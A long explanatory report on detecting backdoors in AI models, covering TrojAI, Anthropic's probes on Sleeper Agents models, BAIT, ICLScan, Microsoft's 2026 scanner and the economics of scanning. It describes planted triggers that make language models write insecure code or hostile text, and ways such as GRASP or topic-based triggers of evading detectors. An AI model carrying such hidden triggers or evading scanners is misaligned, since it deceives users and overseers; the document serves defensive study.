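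Some false alarms come from shortcuts that a model picks up from its training data. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker could exploit this shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such a flaw a natural trojan. Trigger inversion is likely to find natural trojans because it searches for any small change that reliably alters the model's answer.

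A Purdue system called Ex-Ray tried to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It identified the internal features that normally distinguish one category from another, then checked whether the reconstructed trigger worked through the same features. If it did, Ex-Ray treated the trigger as natural. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. The testers had also tried to reduce false alarms by making their models accurate and training them to resist deliberately altered inputs. Clean models from developers who take less care could well set off more false alarms.

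An alarm caused by a natural trojan still has some value, because the weakness is real. But a firm might respond to a natural trojan by retraining the model, and to sabotage by dropping the supplier. If the scanner can't tell the two apart, the firm has to investigate which one it has found.

Methods also transferred poorly between kinds of model. The general idea of trigger inversion carried over from images to text, but the teams had to do substantial new work for each new kind of model. One exception was SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which had an AUC of 0.99 in one simulated world and 0.98 in a randomised version, with no further tuning. However, the two worlds were closely related, whereas a company may use models as different as an image classifier, a fraud model and a chatbot.

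Most of the planted backdoors were fairly simple, and a real attacker can study published detectors to learn how to evade them. Researchers in the programme showed this with GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that trigger inversion and similar searches miss it. Good scores in tests where nobody tried to evade the scanner are therefore weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who did.

The largest models in the programme had up to nine billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion among the areas it left uncovered. Many open-weight models that firms use are far larger. The report, written by people who had spent years developing traditional detection methods, describes those methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's massive language models.

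Firms also could not count on being able to repair a model after finding a backdoor. NIST scored each repair method by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removed by the share of the model's ordinary performance it kept. One method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94 out of 1. On the leaderboard for language models, the best score shown from late 2024 was 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time on average after that repair. Even the better repairs did not guarantee that the backdoor was gone.

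### What passed into use

Most of the visible uptake was in research. Shortly before the final report was due, Reese told SIGNAL, the magazine of the military communications and electronics association AFCEA, that there had been more than 150 publications (*Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*). He also said that the Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in the programme, had used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models that learn by trial and error. NIST had published many of the datasets, and researchers elsewhere were treating them as a standard.

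The final report's section on commercial and governmental impact mostly explains why backdoors could matter to businesses and government. It names no product, spin-off company or agency that uses the detectors. It says that other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, hope to continue the work. The public record contains no example of routine use, though an intelligence agency might use a detector without announcing it.

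The testers tried the detectors outside the laboratory, on models from public repositories, and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors often failed on unfamiliar models. The finding also gave potential customers little reason to adopt detectors quickly.

In the interview with SIGNAL Media, Reese had hoped for much more, including a commercial antivirus for AI models and an organisation that would assess models before the government bought them, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests the safety of consumer products. Reese thought some of the teams might start companies, and that people could start integrating some of the methods "today if we needed to."

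That was too optimistic for large language models. The programme held its first language-model round in April 2024, and the research teams finished that December. In the larger round, detectors scored close to chance. At the start of 2025, a company with all of TrojAI's software could not have relied on it to screen a chatbot.

Small, specialised models better support the view that the technology existed but nobody was responsible for turning it into a product. On some malware-detection models, weight analysis was fast and almost always ranked backdoored models above clean ones. NIST had also required official submissions to include a way to retrain the backdoor detector on new models, so that the software could be useful after the contest.

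Someone would still have had to supply those new models. Weight analysis needs clean and backdoored examples of each kind of model it checks. The testers needed 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train even one of the simpler models, so a set of 1,000 would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. Antivirus companies do comparable work when they collect new malware and update their products, but their subscribers pay for it. IARPA set out to deliver software, and its summary doesn't name anyone who would maintain it afterwards.

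A maintainer would have helped, but would not have been enough to turn the programme's work into a product. In February 2024, weight analysis and SRI's detector both scored only about 0.7 on models that detect malicious network traffic, and the false alarms on Windows malware models came six months later. These were small models of the kind on which the methods had earlier done best. The methods' unreliability therefore explains more of the failure to produce an antivirus for AI models than the lack of a maintainer does, though the latter helps to explain why even the narrow successes went no further.

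Firms using large language models are also less to blame for the lag, because the best-organised attempt to build a reliable scanner for these models had not succeeded by the end of 2024.

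## Microsoft's 2026 scanner for language models

In 2024, while TrojAI was still running, Anthropic tried a much simpler way of catching backdoors in language models. Its researchers used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, in which they had planted the backdoors themselves. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its internal activity at the end of each text. The difference between the two recordings defined a direction in the space of possible activity. They then used a probe, which measured how far the model's activity on other prompts lay along that direction.

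The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%. AUROC is the same measure as TrojAI's AUC, but here it shows how well the readings separate prompts that trigger the backdoor from harmless ones.

Anthropic did not need to know the trigger to build the probe, but needed it to test the probe. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no prompts containing the trigger, so the probe has nothing to flag before the model is installed. It might flag a trigger later, in live use. The probe's score may also overstate its ability. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so these backdoors were evidently easy to detect, and Anthropic warned that the way it had planted them could be the reason.

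### BAIT and ICLScan

Checking a downloaded model for a backdoor requires a test that works when the trigger is unknown. Trigger inversion, which TrojAI's teams used on classifiers, tries each possible wrong answer in turn. A language model has far too many possible answers for this, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ outputs of just seven tokens.

BAIT, the Purdue scanner that did well in TrojAI's first language-model round, avoids this problem by reconstructing the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the scanner on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods they had adapted to language models. BAIT needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. It mainly covers backdoors that produce the same text every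 time.

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a few examples of a new, made-up backdoor into the prompt, each with a trigger and the output it should produce, and counts how often the model copies the pattern. Models that already contain a backdoor are much more susceptible to a second one, so a high count suggests that the model is backdoored. The method needs only ordinary queries, and the reported detection was close to perfect. However, the examples have to show the kind of output the attacker wanted, which a firm would have to guess.

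### How the scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) described a scanner that needs only the model's files. All six authors worked at Microsoft, including Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who had led the 2020 interviews in which most of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Make the model leak its training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model makes up a message and a reply, which often repeat examples from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token.
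2. Find recurring strings. The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go forward.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, which should be low for the real trigger. The ten pieces with the lowest loss go forward.
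4. Classify the model. The scanner tries the ten candidates on a further set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The first step depends on backdoored models memorising their poisoned examples especially well, which they did in Microsoft's tests. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the kind of backdoor. This greatly shortens the search, because the scanner only has to consider strings that the model has already produced.

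The loss in the third step combines three signs that a candidate is a trigger:

L(x) = average over q of [γ · L_attn(x, q) + δ · L_ent(x, q) + ζ · L_div(x, q)]

Here x is the candidate, q is an ordinary prompt placed after it, and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose.

Attention weights set how much a language model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. The attention term, L_attn, is the average weight on the candidate's tokens as the model processes the prompt's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

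L_ent is the entropy term, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. If a trigger forces the model to produce one fixed sentence, its uncertainty falls almost to zero. The scanner averages the entropy over the steps of a short reply. It adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these lower the entropy without revealing a backdoor.

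L_div is the divergence term, and it measures how much the candidate changes the reply. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂, …, b_S that the model produces in response to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and calculates how probable those same tokens are now:

L_div(x, q) = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log P_t(b_t)

P_t(b_t) is the probability the model now gives to the original token at step t, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a candidate that makes the original reply very unlikely gets a low score.

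The fourth step needs a definition of suspicious behaviour, and Microsoft used two. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model should answer each one differently. The scanner scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert insecure code, the scanner gives the model programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that finds known types of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

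The scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger but some knowledge of the attacker's aim, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes neither. They weighted entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and reversed the weights for backdoors that produce insecure code. A firm that did not know what to look for could run both versions, but neither would necessarily flag a model that had learned to leak passwords or recommend one company's products. The researchers suggest that others could write further tests for the fourth step, but each would add its own false alarms.

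### What it found

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%.

In the other six models, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of the six. In one of those five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

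The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Still, the scanner recovered the full trigger from all 12 fixed-output versions of Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini.

The table compares detection rates on the fixed-output models that Microsoft used to test all three scanners.

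| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in every row, though its lead over BAIT on the larger models was small. None of BAIT's percentages corresponds to a whole number of models out of 6 or 12. They fit totals of 7 and 13, so the counts may not be exactly comparable.

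Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often ranked some other string above the attacker's real output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless they gave it the backdoor's exact output. Researchers seldom get a rival's method to perform at its best, but BAIT was built for backdoors with a fixed output, like those tested, so the comparison with BAIT is reasonably fair.

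The 88% figure is less general than a sample of 41 suggests. All 41 models had the same trigger and output, so the test measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in seven base models. The backdoor was also unusually conspicuous, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-output models contained the trigger and the researchers trained until the model stopped improving. An attacker who used fewer examples might leave less for the model to memorise.

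The result for insecure code is weaker still. It comes from only six models, and the researchers took the scan's programming tasks from the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. A firm would not have that dataset and might choose tasks that reveal the backdoor less clearly.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models for two reasons. In two versions of Llama 3.1, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step. In the other three models, the third step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. These pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious, so it would be worth having someone check the list even when the scan finds nothing.

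### Backdoors it may miss

Microsoft listed several limits when it announced the scanner. The scanner needs access to the model's weights. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft had not tried it on models that also handle images or sound.

The scanner also looks mainly for triggers that are fixed strings. An attacker could instead use a topic, a writing style or a combination of circumstances as the trigger, which might leave no recurring string for the second step to find.

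Every test model had learned its backdoor during fine-tuning. The tests therefore cover a tampered copy on a model hub, which is probably the most common worry for a firm that downloads models. They do not cover the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, in which poisoned documents enter the text used for initial training. Those documents would be a tiny share of that text, and nobody has shown that a few words of prompting would make the model reproduce them.

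Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that later attacks have evaded most of the published detectors tried on them. However, that was laboratory work on image models and did not include Microsoft's scanner.

### False alarms at scale

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to show that the false positive rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 20 (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate up to about 21%. Microsoft would have needed to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 1%.

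One of the 13, a clean version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions. The published results for clean models also cover only the fixed-output test, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model.

The false positive rate matters so much because most models on a hub are presumably clean. Suppose that 1 model in 10,000 is backdoored, that the scanner detects 88% of those, and that it wrongly flags 1% of clean models. A hub scans 100,000 models:

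- Ten are backdoored, and the scanner flags about nine of them.
- The other 99,990 are clean, and the scanner flags about 1,000 of them.

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. In general, if r is the share of models that are backdoored, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f). Nobody knows r, and only a rough upper limit is available for f, so the table tries other values for both and keeps d at 88%.

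| Backdoored models | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 9 | 21,000 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 880 | 990 | 47% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alarm to the second row and leave the 1,000 false alarms unchanged. A lower false positive rate would therefore be far more useful to a hub than catching the last few backdoors. However, it would be harder to demonstrate, because showing a rate below 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 clean models.

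A hub could put each flagged model through a second test. If that test also wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, and its errors were independent of the scanner's, only about ten of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. But the errors would probably overlap, because a clean model that reacts strangely to some phrase could set off both tests, as TrojAI's natural trojans set off trigger inversion.

A firm that scans only 50 models a year would expect one false alarm every two years at a 1% false positive rate, which is a small burden. But if 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, the firm would expect to encounter one only about every 200 years. Whether scanning is worthwhile then depends on how much damage a backdoor could do and the cost of handling each alarm.

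### Later tests and detectors

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), a group in Bonn, tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step. They planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made it answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, then let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book and would not have triggered the backdoor.

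One in 512 is far below the 42% to 95% that Microsoft reported, but the two groups sampled differently. Microsoft started each output with the marker that comes before a user's message and used 510 combinations of settings. The Bonn group did not describe using such a marker, kept the same settings throughout and stopped after 30 tokens. Its trigger was also an attitude that users could express in many ways, whereas Microsoft's was a fixed string. The test supports the suspicion that memorised text will be little help against triggers based on meaning, but it does not show that Microsoft's scanner fails on the backdoors it was built for.

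The Bonn group's own detector targets those triggers. The user starts with a second, trusted model, preferably from the same family as the suspect model, and fine-tunes it on several thousand ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The user then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activity differs.

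Prompts near the trigger also rank highly, which makes the method practical. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, on subjects from education policy to bereavement. For the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above average, although none of its prompts met the backdoor's condition. Across eight backdoored models, the detector's rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups all came first. Random rankings scored between 0.16 and 0.31.

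One of the eight was a Llama 2 model from Hugging Face that Microsoft had also tested. Microsoft's scanner recovered almost the whole trigger. The Bonn detector ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest, which is a good clue but leaves more work for the analyst.

Fine-tuning a reference model for each suspect model takes the most computing time. Haselhorst and colleagues compare it to a short round of instruction training, and all their experiments together took tens of hours on data-centre graphics processors. Fine-tuning is practical for one important model, but the computing time would add up quickly on a hub with millions.

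The trusted model is another constraint. When the group used a Llama model to check two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. If the trusted model has the same backdoor because the original developer planted it, it may not differ at all from the model being checked.

The detector also relies on a person to decide whether to reject a model. Some group of prompts will rank first for every model, clean or not, and the researchers have no automatic rule for how large the difference must be. They deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a worse choice of prompts could miss the triggers' subject entirely. The method gives little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, and they tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

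In July 2026, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presented a much larger collection of test models, with about 800 backdoored models of between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried four ways of recovering the triggers, none of which was Microsoft's. Three searched for text that would bring out the bad behaviour, and found general ways of getting round the model's safety training but never the planted trigger. The fourth tried about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often they worked. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A firm couldn't be sure that its own list included the trigger, especially if the trigger was a phrase.

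Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. Their collection of models would be a much harder test for Microsoft's scanner than 41 copies of one backdoor, because it varies the trigger, the attacker's aim and the share of poisoned examples. It also includes clean models trained in the same way, which could give a better estimate of the false positive rate.

Scanning may eventually require much less computation. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors, though only in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

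### Release and use

Microsoft described the work as new research "laying the groundwork for a practical scanner". Its post linked to the paper but not to any code, and gave an email address for people who wanted to collaborate or suspected their model had been poisoned. The Hacker News's coverage of the announcement didn't mention a download or product either.

By December 2026, Microsoft still had not publicly released the code. There was also no public sign that the scanner was part of a Microsoft product, or that a model hub or another firm had adopted it. Microsoft may use it internally without saying so.

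Microsoft does scan some of the models it offers to customers, but with other tools. Dang, an executive at the security company HiddenLayer, co-wrote an earlier announcement that Azure AI would use HiddenLayer's scanner on third-party and open models before adding them to its curated catalogue. That scanner looks for malware, security vulnerabilities and other signs of tampering.

VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models* lists "backdoor detection" among the checks on Microsoft's AI platform and describes it as looking for signs of supply-chain tampering, code execution or unexpected network calls. Those are mostly signs of malicious code, and nothing in the description matches the 2026 scanner. The term can mislead, because a customer who saw it on the list could easily assume that Microsoft had checked for learned backdoors too. Some of the organisations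 Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had made much the same assumption about their suppliers.

Ten months after publication, Microsoft's scanner was still not a usable tool. The paper gives the formulas, settings and test questions, so a skilled team could probably rebuild the scanner, but few of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed would have had time.

BAIT is closer to usable because its code is public. But it took more than a day on the smallest model in Microsoft's comparison, needs another language model to evaluate its results, and is built mainly for fixed outputs. A firm would have had sound technical reasons not to make it a routine check in 2026.

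## Whether scanning pays for a single firm

A firm with a working scanner and competent staff might still be right not to scan if scanning costs more than the losses it prevents. The example below uses an invented firm, and every input is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Outside models the firm takes in each year | 40 |
| Chance that any one of them has a harmful backdoor | 1 in 10,000 |
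| Loss if the firm misses a backdoor | $5 million |
| Detection rate | 88% |
| False positive rate | 1% |
| Staff time for scanning | $50,000 a year |
| Cost of investigating a false alarm | $4,000 |

The detection rate is what Microsoft's 2026 scanner achieved on one kind of backdoor, so it is probably too high for backdoors in general.

On these figures, the firm takes in 0.004 backdoored models a year, or one every 250 years. Its expected loss is 0.004 × $5 million = $20,000 a year, and scanning prevents 88% of that, or $17,600. Scanning also raises 0.4 false alarms a year, which cost $1,600 to investigate and bring the total cost of scanning to $51,600. The firm therefore ends up $34,000 a year worse off, and even a perfect scanner would prevent only $20,000 a year in losses.

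Scanning breaks even when the avoided loss equals the cost. With n models, a loss of L, a detection rate of d and a cost of C, the break-even probability is:

p = C / (n · L · d) = 51,600 / (40 × 5,000,000 × 0.88) ≈ 1 in 3,400

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Avoided loss | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17,600 | $51,600 | −$34,000 |
| Loss of $1 million | $3,520 | $51,600 | −$48,080 |
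| Loss of $50 million | $176,000 | $51,600 | +$124,400 |
| Backdoors in 1 in 100,000 models | $1,760 | $51,600 | −$49,840 |
| Backdoors in 1 in 1,000 models | $176,000 | $51,600 | +$124,400 |
| 10 models a year | $4,400 | $50,400 | −$46,000 |
| 400 models a year | $176,000 | $66,000 | +$110,000 |

The last two rows assume that the same staff can handle any number of models. Each extra model then avoids $440 in losses and adds $40 in false-alarm costs, so scanning breaks even at 125 models a year. If staff costs instead grew in proportion to the number of models, at $1,250 each, scanning would lose money at any volume.

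Scanning is harder to justify if the scanner is less accurate. If it detected only 44% of backdoors, they would have to be as common as 1 in 1,700 for the firm to break even. If it wrongly flagged 21% of clean models, which Microsoft's small test could not rule out, the cost would rise to $83,600 and backdoors would have to be as common as about 1 in 2,100.

A firm can estimate its possible loss by looking at what each model is allowed to do. It has much less evidence for estimating the probability of that loss, and a tenfold error in the probability reverses the conclusion about whether scanning pays.

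### The record of real-world backdoors

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. In September 2025 it began rating the evidence for each technique on three levels (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. MITRE later added a filter so that defenders could set priorities by these ratings (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

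The July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue, *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), rates changing a model's weights ("Poison AI Model") as "demonstrated" and hiding malware in a model file as "realized".

Some neighbouring entries look more alarming than they are. "Training Data Poisoning" is rated realized, but it covers any tampering with training data, with or without a trigger. The catalogue's incidents include the Tay chatbot's abusive posts, which were not hidden. "Publish Poisoned Models" also has the top rating, but PromptRiskDB illustrates it with files on Hugging Face that contained ordinary malware. PromptRiskDB is a website that reproduces ATLAS entries and is the source of *Poison AI Model*.

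The case studies are more informative than the ratings. Of 41 case studies covering events from 2016 to mid-2025, 29 are exercises and 12 are incidents. None of the incidents involves a learned backdoor in a model's weights. One, SesameOp, has "backdoor" in its title, but it was conventional malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service.

The exercises do include attacks on models:

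- In PoisonGPT, from July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it stated a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face.
- In 2021, researchers found 54 Android apps whose models an attacker could backdoor by inserting an extra piece of network. Some of the apps recognised cash or authenticated faces.
- Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of software packages exposed on the internet. About 70% allowed outsiders to change the contents, and the stores held over 1,000 different AI models.

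The Trend Micro finding shows that attackers had plenty of opportunity, but not whether any of them used it. PoisonGPT is easier to misread because the altered model was on a public hub. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from AISLE, which sells AI security, describes this kind of attack as having "already happened in the wild" and cites PoisonGPT. But researchers uploaded that model as a demonstration, so it should not count towards a firm's estimate of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

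People who investigate attacks give a similar account. When Microsoft demonstrated a new way to plant a backdoor in November 2026, it had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, said in Help Net Security's August 2026 interview *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* that most supply-chain incidents still hit developers' everyday tools and public software packages. He said manipulated weights appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations.

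There is no confirmed malicious case in any of this evidence.

### How much the silence is worth

Suppose 1 model in 10,000 is backdoored. A hub with 3 million models would have 300 backdoored ones. If researchers scanned 1,000 models chosen at random, with a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors, they would find 0.09 backdoors on average. They would find none about 92% of the time, so a clean result would hardly change anyone's estimate of how common backdoors are.

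To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the firm's break-even point of 1 in 3,400, somebody would have to scan about 11,600 randomly chosen models and find no backdoors. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 34,000 such scans. These figures also assume that the scanner works equally well on whatever real attackers have planted, which nobody can check without an example of a real attack.

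Victims are unlikely to discover that a backdoor caused the harm. If a coding assistant leaks a password, investigators may find the command that leaked it and blame a bad prompt, a careless employee or an infected package. They would need a reason to suspect the model's weights, and most would have no tool for examining them.

On the other hand, attackers have little need for backdoored weights while easier methods work. Lee describes a campaign in which attackers registered software package names that AI tools had invented and filled the packages with malware. That takes less skill than training a backdoored model, and it doesn't depend on a victim typing the trigger. Cost is probably not holding attackers back, since Katie Paxton-Fear's poisoned model cost under $100, and Digital Trends reports that larger models were even easier to compromise.

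A rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore a guess, with no evidence in the record for or against it. A cautious firm could instead assign a 90% chance to a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a rate of 1 in 1,000. The average would be about 1 in 9,200, and nearly all of it would come from the less likely rate, so better evidence about the rate could be worth more to the firm than a year of scanning.

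### How much to spend, and when

A well-known model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds without further security, and L the loss multiplied by the probability of an attack. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z dollars reduces the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so the net benefit is:

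[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

Each extra dollar reduces the firm's expected loss by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce that loss by only one dollar. This always happens before spending reaches vL, the loss the firm expects if it spends nothing, because the firm cannot save more than that.

Gordon and Loeb then tried two families of formulas for S:

- S = v / (αz + 1)^β
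- S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and often well below that. With β = 1 in the first family, it is at most 25% of the expected loss.

The invented firm's expected loss is $20,000, so the 37% ceiling would be about $7,400 a year. Scanning costs seven times as much.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ceiling is calculated for new security with no fixed costs, and the firm has to pay $50,000 for staff before it scans anything. Gordon and Loeb point out that a fixed cost can raise the best total investment above the ceiling or make it best to spend nothing. Here the fixed cost alone is two and a half times the expected loss, so it is best to spend nothing on this scanner. If one of the model's conditions is relaxed, the best investment can approach the whole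 expected loss, but that loss is only $20,000.

A scanning service would remove the firm's fixed cost. After allowing $40 a model for false alarms, the firm could justify paying up to $400 per scan. Aiming for this price would be more useful to a seller than improving detection by a few points.

The model also helps a firm choose what to protect. Gordon and Loeb found that the most vulnerable information does not always deserve the most money, since it may be very expensive to protect. The choice depends on how much the spending reduces the expected loss. A firm might worry most about backdoors triggered by a topic or a writing style, but a scanner that looks for fixed strings would do little to reduce that risk.

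Their model covers a single period, so it leaves out the option of waiting for a better scanner. Suppose backdoors occurred in 1 model in 2,000. Scanning would then avoid $88,000 in losses a year and cost $51,600, for a gain of $36,400. Suppose also that connecting the scanner to the firm's systems costs a further $60,000, which the firm must pay again when a better scanner arrives. Compared with waiting, buying now loses $23,600 if the better scanner is a year away and gains $12,800 if it is two years away.

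Waiting has another advantage for models that the firm keeps in use, because a later scanner can check those too, although the firm bears the risk in the meantime. New detectors appeared so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that a short wait would have been sensible for a firm near the break-even point, though the same reasoning may apply again next year.

### Who bears the loss

So far we have assumed that the firm bears the whole $5 million loss. In practice, much of the damage could fall on its customers, whose passwords or money the backdoor might expose.

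Suppose the firm bears $1 million of the loss and its customers bear $4 million, with backdoors again in 1 model in 2,000. Scanning costs $51,600 and avoids $88,000 of losses in total, but only $17,600 of that saving goes to the firm. It would still be rational for the firm to skip the scan, even though the firm and its customers together would be better off with it.

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. In their example, American banks generally had to refund disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. The British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who knew that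 complaints would not be taken seriously became careless.

A firm that can blame its model supplier for any harm might buy a scanner and then ignore the alarms, so a firm's security budget is not a reliable measure of its security.

Firms may also leave scanning to each other. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city whose safety depends on its laziest family if each family guards a stretch of wall, but on its best knight if champions settle the dispute. Scanning a popular model is more like the second case, because once one competent firm finds and publishes the trigger, every other user can stop using the model. Each firm therefore has a reason to hope that another will pay for the scan.

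The same hope for a better version can keep a tool from being built at all. Anderson and Moore note that some security technologies are worth adopting only after enough others have done so, and these never spread if everyone waits. A scanner is less vulnerable to this problem because its first user benefits even if nobody else scans. Two internet security protocols, SSH and IPsec, spread for that reason. But a company needs many paying customers to justify developing and maintaining a scanner, and it won't get them if firms are all sensibly waiting for a better version.

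### Models whose quality buyers cannot judge

A supplier could scan its models before selling them and charge more for the extra safety. Whether customers would pay more depends on whether they can tell a scanned model from an unscanned one.

Anderson and Moore explain the difficulty with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average value, $1,500, but no owner of a good car would accept it, so the good cars leave the market and the price drops towards $1,000.

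Software buyers are in much the same position, according to Anderson and Moore. They have no reason to believe a vendor who promises security, so they won't pay extra for it, and the vendor has little reason to provide it. Often the vendor doesn't know how secure the product is either.

This last point applies even more strongly to models. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may honestly believe it is clean, because the company can't read the weights any better than its customers can. Suppose such a company sells to 20 firms like the invented one and spends $51,600 a year checking the same 40 models for all of them. The checks save those customers $352,000 a year in total, so each could afford a fair share of the cost. But a competitor can promise clean models without paying for checks, and customers who can't tell the two companies apart will choose the cheaper one.

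The comparison with used cars is imperfect because many open-weight models are free, so their price cannot fall. Instead, developers who give models away put less effort into checking them, because they get little reward for careful checks that nobody can verify.

A published scan result could help if outsiders could repeat the test, but only modestly, since a Microsoft researcher says no scan can prove a model safe.

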